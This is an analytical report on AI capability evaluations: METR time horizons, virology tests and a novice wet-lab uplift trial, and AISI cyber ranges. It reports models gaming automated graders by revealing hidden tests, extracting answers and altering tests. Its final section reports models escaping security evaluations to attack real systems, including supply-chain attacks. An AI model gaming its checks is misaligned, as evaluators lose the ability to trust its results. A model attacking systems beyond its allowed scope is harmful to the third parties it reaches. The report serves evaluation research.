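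The published horizons have also become less precise as models have improved. Estimating a 50% horizon requires many tasks that the model fails about half the time, and long tasks are expensive to build and time. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on May 8, 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

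The human completion times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in those times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the growth rate.

Stronger models have also become better at exploiting automated graders. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the runs with cheating. A maintainer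 reading the submission might well have noticed cheating that a program can't detect by only checking whether the tests pass.

METR has begun to add tasks that people grade. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one new task, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR's researchers would find useful. The researchers found none of the designs useful.

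## Written biology tests in place of laboratory work

A maintainer can judge a patch in minutes, so METR could check automated grading against maintainers' judgments with fairly little effort. The same kind of check in biology takes months and a fully equipped laboratory. Governments and AI companies fear that an AI system will help someone without training make a dangerous virus. Evaluators have mostly studied this risk with written questions.

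In 2025 a forecast of epidemic risk used one of these written tests, on which the best AI model had outscored nearly all the expert virologists who took it. A randomised trial then measured how much that year's models helped novices with laboratory work. Novices with access to the models finished the main workflow no more often than novices without them.

### Troubleshooting on paper

SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) because most biology benchmarks, including WMDP, resemble exams. Laboratory work depends heavily on troubleshooting, which virologists tend to learn from colleagues instead of textbooks. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the test's 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. Each question presents a practical problem with an experiment and asks what went wrong or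 what to do next. The questions came from 68 virologists, who averaged nearly six years of research experience and drew on their own work. Other experts reviewed every question, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also left out general methods of molecular and cell biology and the most hazardous material.

In the test's usual format, each question lists four to ten statements, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies a newer version of the test. An answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so a blind guess rarely succeeds.

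All-or-nothing scoring also exaggerates differences in accuracy. Suppose every question has seven statements and a person judges each one correctly 81% of the time, independently of the others. That person would get all seven right on about 23% of questions (0.81⁷). Someone who judges each statement correctly 89% of the time would score about 44%, nearly twice as high.

On SecureBio's virology test, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Those percentages cover different sets of questions, but o3 also outperformed 94% of the experts when compared with each one on the questions that expert had answered. SecureBio cautiously interprets this as showing that o3 was better than most individual experts at identifying the consensus of their field, because the answer key records what a few virologists agreed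 on.

Models have improved since. Reflection AI tested 13 open models, which anyone can download, on the 107 text-only questions in the July 2026 version. The best model scored 56.4%, while experts scored 21.1%. In the same report, Reflection AI warns that the test does not directly measure success in a laboratory or how much a model helps its user.

A user who asks a VCT question has already started an experiment, noticed that something is wrong, and described it in technical language, perhaps with a good photograph. A novice may never get that far. SecureBio acknowledges this objection but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a novice to the point of needing expert advice, a disagreement that no written test can settle.

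### A forecast that depended on the test

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) how particular AI capabilities would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate of the annual risk in 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

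Most respondents did not expect an AI model to match the best team until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio then compared o3 with the teams and found that it had already done so by April 2025.

It's tempting to conclude that the risk of an epidemic was therefore 1.5% a year. To see what the two numbers commit a forecaster to, let E be the epidemic and C the condition that AI matches the team. Then

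P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C).

If P(E) is 0.3% and P(E | C) is 1.5%, P(C) can be at most 20%, because P(E | C) × P(C) cannot exceed P(E). A forecaster who gave both median answers must therefore have thought the match unlikely, and should in principle have raised their estimate of P(E) to 1.5% on learning that it had happened.

But the 1.5% figure is a conditional forecast, so it may include risk that the condition itself doesn't cause. Respondents who imagined AI matching top virologists so soon may also have imagined AI advancing quickly in many other ways, and those other advances could account for much of the extra risk. The figure therefore isn't an estimate of how much danger a company would add by training a model to do well on the VCT, or remove by lowering the model's score.

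Another of the survey's scenarios suggests that respondents read a great deal into the test. When the Institute asked them to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert's risk estimate was 1.25%, slightly below the estimate for the test score. The two conditions differ in more than one way, so the answers need not be inconsistent. Still, the virus is much closer to the target task, and one would expect it to matter more. (With protections against jailbreaking and a legal duty for DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, the 1.25% fell to 0.4%.)

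The Institute surveyed 77 respondents in a later study, after o3 had matched the team. Their median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the event was defined more broadly to include outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. This suggests that o3's result did not have the effect on forecasts that the first survey implied. However, the two surveys had different panels, and some respondents may not have known about o3. Others perhaps found the result less alarming once they saw how little else had changed.

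### What companies were testing

AI companies also relied on written tests. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, covered what eight developers had published about their biology tests. Ho and Berg found nothing on the subject from four of them. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

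Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative than the two other common benchmarks, WMDP and LAB-Bench. LAB-Bench is a set of questions about general biology research, and one part asks the model to find errors that the designers inserted into published procedures. A real attacker would have the correct version, so it is unclear what skill the score represents. Both benchmarks were also largely saturated by mid-2025.

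The remaining tests were hard to judge because companies described them only briefly. For example, Anthropic set a threshold of fivefold uplift in one trial where people without AI scored 25%. Five times 25% is 125%, and Anthropic's document did not explain whether a score could exceed 100%. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy prevents misuse, but they doubt that the need for secrecy explains omissions like this one.

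Ho and Berg also found that the tests barely covered the two obstacles that sceptics stress most, which are access to equipment and materials and *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people acquire by doing a task and find hard to put into words. They concluded that the written tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was largely right to tighten its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule the danger out.

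### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran its trial that summer. According to a post by one of the researchers (METR, 2026), the trial tested whether a novice could use AI to perform laboratory tasks that they could not do without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

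The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group.

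Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core workflow. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, so participants had to work out which materials to use. Staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in. The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, which prevented them from choosing a more favorable one later.

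Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core workflow (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

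The AI group did, however, have higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded in cell culture with AI and 62.5% without it, which was a significant difference.

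So few people finished the core workflow that Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a single statistical model. In this model, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered analysis.

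They also split the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each. The AI group was ahead on 21, but these leads are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. If AI mainly helped people get started, that alone would put the AI group ahead at many later steps. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, fairly describes the results as a positive trend without statistical significance on the most demanding measure.

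### The same generation of models on written tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also gave novices AI models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Their participants worked only on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people, who could program, typically did one longer task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

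AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making them about three and a half times as accurate. In the paper's abstract, they are described as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The odds ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which would put the novices' accuracy with AI between about 12% and 27%.

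On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which was better than the experts' 22.2% but much worse than o3 had done alone. On most of the tests with comparable scores, the best model alone beat the novices who were using models. Even when novices only had to submit an answer, their results fell short of what the models could do.

AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets of tasks, where participants scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given participants the main scientific paper on which those tasks relied. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the search for sources, where AI would have helped most. The evidence is imperfect, because some models refused to answer and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, but it suggests that giving everyone the right document, the human equivalent of oracle retrieval, can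 erase uplift.

The two studies used different people and different tasks, so they are not a paired comparison. Success rates without AI were also much higher for some of the laboratory work. In cell culture the rate was 55.3%, so a 3.5-fold increase was impossible. Odds ratios avoid this ceiling. The odds ratio was about 1.8 for cell culture, below the whole confidence interval for the written tasks, and about 0.8 for the core workflow. AI from the same period appears to have helped novices considerably more with the written tasks than with laboratory work.

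### What forecasters had expected

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the predictions with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows the median prediction for the share of each trial group that would complete the core workflow. The last column is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

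| Respondents | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The trial is good evidence against the 27% forecast, despite its small number of successes. If 27% of novices with AI could finish, about 21 of the 77 should have done so, and the chance of seeing four or fewer is well under one in 10,000. The true rate for this group was probably between 2% and 13%. The trial clearly showed that the rates in both groups were low, though it had little power to detect a difference between them.

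Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and virologists were furthest off. Yet the virologists' medians imply the smallest benefit from AI, a ratio of 1.3, near the pooled estimate of 1.42. The virologists seem to have misjudged how hard the work would be for beginners more than how much AI would help. This may be due to chance, since there were only 17 virologists and their answers varied so much.

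Three months later, 65 of the respondents learned the result and answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. A small change is reasonable, because the question covered accidental laboratory leaks as well as attacks, and a trial of 2025 models provides limited evidence about 2028.

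Respondents also estimated the risk if the trial were repeated with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded. The first survey had produced a higher estimate, 1.5%, based on a written test score. The two panels can't be compared exactly, but it is odd that a test score would raise the estimated risk more than seeing half of a group of novices complete the work.

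Most respondents did not expect a dramatic change soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

### Did the tests mislead, or was the trial too weak?

One reading of these results is that written tests greatly overstated how much AI would help. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in technical language and already know what to ask. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know which follow-up question would expose it. The capabilities that a test measures also help only if people use them. More than two thirds of VCT questions include an image, but 40% of the trial's AI group never uploaded one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

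The models' advice was also a problem, along with poor technique and poor questions. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed this too. In one of the core tasks, people with AI requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

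Models that beat virologists on the VCT gave bad advice to beginners in the trial, perhaps partly because the VCT leaves out general molecular and cell biology, and the trial included a good deal of it. A high score on specialised troubleshooting was a poor guide to whether a model could help with more basic steps. Those steps were evidently not easy for the models, even though people found the specialists' questions harder.

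Alternatively, the trial may have been too small to detect an effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculated that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from the 6.6% observed without AI to about 12%.

The trial's result also may not hold for other models or other people. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those the participants had used. Better advice may not be enough for a novice to finish, but it removes one of the obstacles found in the conversations. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that the first person to cause harm with AI's help will probably be someone who could almost have done it already. A trained biologist who gets stuck on one step is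 much closer than a novice to the user that the VCT assumes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

In other respects the trial was easier than the target task. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did the stages of the workflow as separate tasks, some of them simplified. Ho and Berg predicted before the trial that such studies could err in either direction, overstating the danger by supplying the infrastructure, or understating it by ending too soon or using people less determined than an attacker. So the 5.2% figure is neither an estimate of what share of novices could make a virus at home with AI nor an upper limit on what a more capable user could do.

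Both readings can be right because they concern different claims. The trial shows clearly that o3's VCT score did not mean it could turn beginners into competent virologists. It provides much less evidence about modest uplift, trained users or current models.

The trial doesn't support relying on inexperience as a safeguard either. More than half of the novices without AI managed cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so people in biosecurity risk relying too much on attackers' lack of practice. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the whole core workflow in eight weeks, which suggests that inexperience is still an obstacle, though overcoming it may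 take time and persistence more than talent.

### Agents and robots

In newer tests, AI systems do work instead of answering questions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models software tools and three tasks that combine biology with programming. Every model that attempted a task beat the median human expert on it. Between 9 and 13 experts did each task, and their average scores ranged from 20% to 33%.

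The format favoured the models because each task required code, while many biologists would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand. Some of the experts' errors were programming errors. The comparison shows that agents are better than most of these experts at this kind of computer work, but not that they are better biologists.

Liu and colleagues also checked one of the tasks in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, while a human assistant prepared the equipment and reported any error messages to the model. The procedure worked in all three attempts, but this is a very small sample. A system that succeeded only 40% of the time would succeed three times in a row about 6% of the time.

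The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation. In simulation, it often submitted its work without checking it thoroughly. In the laboratory, the assistant kept running the instructions and reporting any errors back to the model until none remained. A computer-based test can therefore understate how well a model performs in practice, if practice gives it more chances to correct itself.

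This experiment removed the most obvious obstacle for novices, working with their own hands. It still required a laboratory, a robot and someone to set it up, and the procedure was a standard one with published instructions. But it weakens any argument that AI will remain harmless in biology because beginners are clumsy. The trial measured people following a chatbot's advice, and an agent that controls equipment is another way to get the same result.

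### Ranking the evidence

SecureBio's article on evidence ranks four kinds from least to most convincing: theoretical arguments, tests of models on a computer, uplift trials in real laboratories, and actual incidents or near misses. SecureBio builds computer-based tests, so it has an interest in defending them, but it concedes that researchers poorly understand how test scores relate to potential harm.

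Its main argument for written tests is practical. Developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a trial large enough to be informative costs millions. Researchers might repeat such a trial once a year, but companies release new models much more often. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the models most of their participants had used were no longer the best available.

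SecureBio also values tests because a low score can help rule out risk, but the VCT is losing this use because downloadable models now score more than twice as high as experts on its text-only questions. A trial may not provide that evidence either, since an underpowered one can miss a real effect. SecureBio warns that people may take a study as evidence of no risk even though its design could not have detected the risk, and it considers wrongly dismissing a risk far worse than raising a false alarm.

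SecureBio proposes using occasional trials to find out which cheap tests can be trusted. Vaccine researchers similarly use antibody levels in the blood to estimate whether a vaccine will protect people, once trials have shown that those levels correlate with protection. SecureBio calls the equivalent for AI "correlates of uplift". Researchers would record where a model's advice to participants was inadequate, write test questions about those points, and check whether newer models answer them correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues took the first steps in their reanalysis.

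The difficult step is showing that a better score on those questions leads to more success in the laboratory. One trial with nine successes cannot establish that. Researchers would need several trials, with models that differ in how much they help, to see whether uplift rises with test scores.

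## Practice networks and hints in place of real intrusions

A cybersecurity test can come much closer to its target task than a biology test can, because real attackers also work on computers. Evaluators can build an isolated copy of a company's network and let a model attack it for a few hundred dollars. The copy still leaves things out, and evaluators often give the model help that a real attacker would not have. In 2026, models under test also entered real organisations' systems, which provided some evidence from outside the simulations.

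### From quiz questions to defended systems

Cyber tests form a rough ladder, from written questions at the bottom to real attacks at the top.

| Test | What the model does | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Answers questions about security | Running a command, seeing it fail and trying again |
| Capture-the-flag exercise | Retrieves a hidden string from a small system built to be broken | A large network, monitoring, and any doubt that a way in exists |
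| Known flaw in real software | Exploits a flaw that the evaluator has chosen | Often, finding the flaw |
| Simulated company network | Works through many linked machines to reach a goal | Staff, a security team and often the initial break-in |
| Real defended system | Carries out the whole attack | Nothing |

Capture-the-flag exercises come from hacking competitions for people. The AI Security Institute (AISI) started with public exercises and then built its own simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the exercises were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders do. Models have also become much better at them. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, but it took over the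 simulated network The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts.

### The same flaws with and without a description

Telling a model which flaw to attack is similar to oracle retrieval in coding tests. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, measured how much this helps. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that a system's owner hasn't yet fixed. The researchers reproduced 15 of them in a sandbox and gave a GPT-4 agent the public description of each flaw, along with tools that included web search.

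GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts when given the description, but only one (7%) without it. With so few flaws, the true rates could be from about 60% to 98% with the description and from almost zero to 32% without it, but these ranges don't overlap. Memory is unlikely to explain the high score, since 11 of the flaws were newer than the model's training data and GPT-4 exploited nine of those.

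The 87% figure also depends on the five attempts, since only 40% of individual attempts succeeded. A failed attempt has little consequence for an attacker in a sandbox, but on a monitored system each failure might alert someone.

Without the description, GPT-4 correctly identified five of the flaws but exploited only one of them. This may be only weak evidence that the description helped with more than the search. If the model found each flaw in just one of its five attempts, it had only one chance to exploit each. At 40% per attempt, it would exploit two of the five flaws on average, so exploiting only one would not be unusual. Difficulty in finding the flaws could therefore account for most of the gap.

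GPT-4 also took about as many actions without the description as with it, although without it the model had to find the vulnerability too. Fang and colleagues suspected that the limited length of the model's input was partly responsible, and thought that better planning would help. The 7% figure may therefore reflect the limits of a simple 2024 agent as much as the difficulty of the search. None of the nine other models they tested, including GPT-3.5, exploited any vulnerabilities even with the descriptions. Withholding the descriptions could not have lowered those scores, so a paired comparison only works if the models can do at least some of the easier tasks.

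Whether the description makes the test unrealistically easy depends on the attacker. A criminal targeting companies that are slow to install updates can read the same public description, so the higher figure applies, although the criminal must still find a company running the faulty software. The lower figure is closer to the task of finding an unknown flaw, but it may still be too high because every system in the experiment contained a serious flaw.

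The 2024 paper's abstract gives both figures. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives only the 87% in its summary of the experiment. It mentions that the flaws were public, but a reader could easily miss that the agent had descriptions of them.

### Hints as part of the design

Later benchmarks built such help into their design, so that evaluators can report how much a model received. Cybench, from 2024, has 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, each with a series of smaller questions that lead towards the flag. The model gets only the task in unguided mode and works through the questions in order in guided mode. The difference between the two scores helps show whether a model lacks the necessary skills or has them but can't work out what to do next.

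CyberGym, from 2025, tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software, and has four levels of information. At the lowest level, the model gets only the faulty code. The standard level adds a written description of the flaw, the next adds a record of the crash it causes, and the highest adds the developers' fix. A CyberGym score therefore means little without the level. At the standard level, a high score shows that a model can turn a description into a working demonstration, but not whether it could have found the flaw unaided.

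Using newer flaws can change a score as much as withholding a hint. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* (noze.it, 2026) reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder test, ExploitGym. The model may have seen some of the older flaws in training, so the original test may partly measure memory. But the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so memory may not explain the whole 61-point gap.

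### Simulated company networks

In the Institute's earlier simulated networks, the attacker started with access, and the designers had built in a route to follow. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these networks, after Mythos Preview, and the Institute took this as a sign that the gains weren't limited to one model family.

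*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had succeeded in 3 of 10, and with so few attempts the difference could be chance. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, the industrial network that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who had concluded from the earlier failure that the model couldn't carry out industrial attacks would have had to withdraw that conclusion after one update.

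*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) used results from The Last Ones in a model of the harm that AI might add to cybercrime. The paper called these results the best public proxy available, but warned that they do not directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed. One reason is that the test always starts with the same access, whereas real attackers have to get in and can choose among several ways of doing so.

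The Institute expected Zero Energy, its December 2026 network with no planted weaknesses, to remain difficult for some time. The network took five months to design, build and secure, and had been through a security design review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and they had to work out the rest themselves.

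| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The counts come from Thesis9, and the times come from the Institute's technical report. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises that report. A fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate above about 73% on this network, with 95% confidence.

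A limit on a test can strongly affect its result. If the Institute had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least 6 of its 11 completed runs. Thesis9 adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Its failure therefore doesn't show that the network was too hard for it.

### What the test conditions do to the result

The largest gap in these tests is the lack of a security team. Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. Mythos Preview's success rate of 3 in 10 on The Last Ones sets a rough upper limit on how often it would succeed against a defended version. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% sets no such limit, so it might succeed just as often against a defended version, or never.

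Irregular's tests suggest that defenders could make a considerable difference. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's network attack exercises, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on its evasion exercises, almost the same as the older model's 51%. These exercises don't simulate a working security team, but they indicate that evasion, which Zero Energy didn't test, improved much less than the skills it did test. A median run of 15 hours would also give defenders who were monitoring the network a long time to notice the attack.

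Switching off the safeguards is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, since refusals would hide its abilities. But it makes the result a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with the same model. OpenAI's safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring users, and OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that would get through could be higher or lower than the remaining 8.5%. Someone can rephrase a refused request and try again, but an attack like the one on Zero Energy requires the model to keep cooperating for hours, which gives the safeguards many chances to stop it.

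The result with safeguards off may be a better guide to the future, because people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that open-weight models lagged behind the best models by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, and later tests found narrower gaps. AISI cautioned that these findings didn't predict whether open-weight models would match more recent jumps in capability, such as Mythos Preview's.

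A setup error in the test network gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the Institute intended. They had no login details, but they effectively began as attackers who already had a foothold. The result therefore shows what the models can do after getting in, but doesn't estimate their chance of getting in. They might have succeeded without the error, but these runs don't show whether they would have. Thesis9 reports that the next version will test two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold. This paired comparison would show how much the error helped.

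Several smaller differences from real networks may have made the attack easier or harder. Zorz notes that the Institute had to turn off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and that the software lacked the latest security updates. Both probably made the attack easier. The network was also smaller than most companies', with no cloud services, no old and forgotten systems, and no real users. An attacker has less to search in such a network, but fewer of other people's mistakes to exploit. The models had no internet access, unlike most real attackers. So Zero Energy is not easier in every way than an attack on a typical company, and a model that failed it might still be able to break into one.

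The Institute says people should read its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models' abilities, since better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human helper could all improve on these runs. But competent defenders could keep the success rate against real companies much lower than 100%, so the results don't set a minimum for that rate.

### Why the "Critical" rating has support

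In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. By November, it had rated the GPT-6.2 models Critical in their system card. The Institute tested the models itself, and its tests left out difficulties of real intrusions. It still considers its results consistent with the rating because of how OpenAI defines the level.

Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach Critical in either of two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them, all without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy simulates a single company, so it does not test the first ability, but it is relevant to the second. The Astra models received only a goal, the network followed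 many standard defensive practices, and the models did what the Institute calls "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen on its earlier networks.

The definition doesn't require the attack to go undetected or the safeguards to be on. Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's levels as based on capability, meaning what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's cyber threshold concerns how much additional harm to expect. The missing security team and the disabled safeguards would matter much more under Google DeepMind's wording than under OpenAI's.

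Two parts of the definition are harder to satisfy. An attack that starts from an accidental foothold is not quite "end-to-end", so the setup error weakens the case for the rating more than the disabled safeguards do. The definition also doesn't specify how well protected a "hardened" target must be. GPT-6 Astra broke into the Institute's hardened network every time it completed a run, yet Irregular found that the same model had no success against "fully hardened" targets. These results are consistent if Irregular set a higher standard, but they show that a company could reach a different rating by interpreting "hardened" more strictly. The Institute's support for OpenAI's rating is reasonable, particularly since the rating leads to tighter precautions, but it doesn't show that the models can defeat well-defended companies.

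### Solving a task by the wrong route

The Institute noticed and reported its setup error. Other evaluators have also discovered that their tests contained easier routes. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes several cases in a late 2025 page on cheating. METR saw models change the tests or the scoring code, or find an existing answer. On SWE-bench Verified, agents looked up later versions of the code in the project's history. Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models searching the web for benchmark answers. When it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

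Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured the tendency more directly. They altered common benchmarks so that models could pass the tasks only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. If that pattern holds, a benchmark with loopholes may exaggerate progress, because newer models gain points by getting better at exploiting the loopholes as well as at the task itself.

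For measurement purposes, NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or understood the intention. This is sensible because a loophole makes the score misleading either way. But it is awkward for security tests, because much of what a skilled attacker does is find routes that the designer overlooked. A model that gets the flag through a mistake in the test's own software has shown a real ability, but not the one the evaluator meant to measure. Its score then can't show whether it could exploit the intended flaw, and gives it an unfair advantage over a model that attempted the task as set.

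Zero Energy avoids part of this problem by having no official solution, so any way through the simulated company's defences counts. But evaluators still need to separate weaknesses in the company from weaknesses in the equipment that runs the test, such as the setup error.

### When models entered real systems

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got outside their security evaluations and reached real-world systems in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed one of these cases in July, when it said its models had hacked Hugging Face (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026).

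According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the evaluators had asked the models only to complete a cybersecurity test, but some of the models attacked real targets outside the test. At least some of these attacks went through the supply chain, the software and services a target relies on.

These incidents provide a kind of evidence that simulated networks alone can't. Nobody had built the targets to be broken into, planted a route, or adjusted the difficulty to give a useful score. One confirmed entry is enough to show that models can break into some real systems, which refutes any claim that they succeed only in artificial surroundings.

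The incidents provide much less evidence about how often a model would succeed, or against whom. According to Martin, the models got in through basic means in most of the cases, which suggests that the targets were weak at the point of entry. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. The incidents can't supply that chance, because they include a handful of successes but no count of attempts. Five entries would be alarming if they came from ten attempts, but much less so if they came from ten thousand. Companies are also more likely to notice and disclose a successful entry than a failed attempt, so the known cases are not a fair sample.

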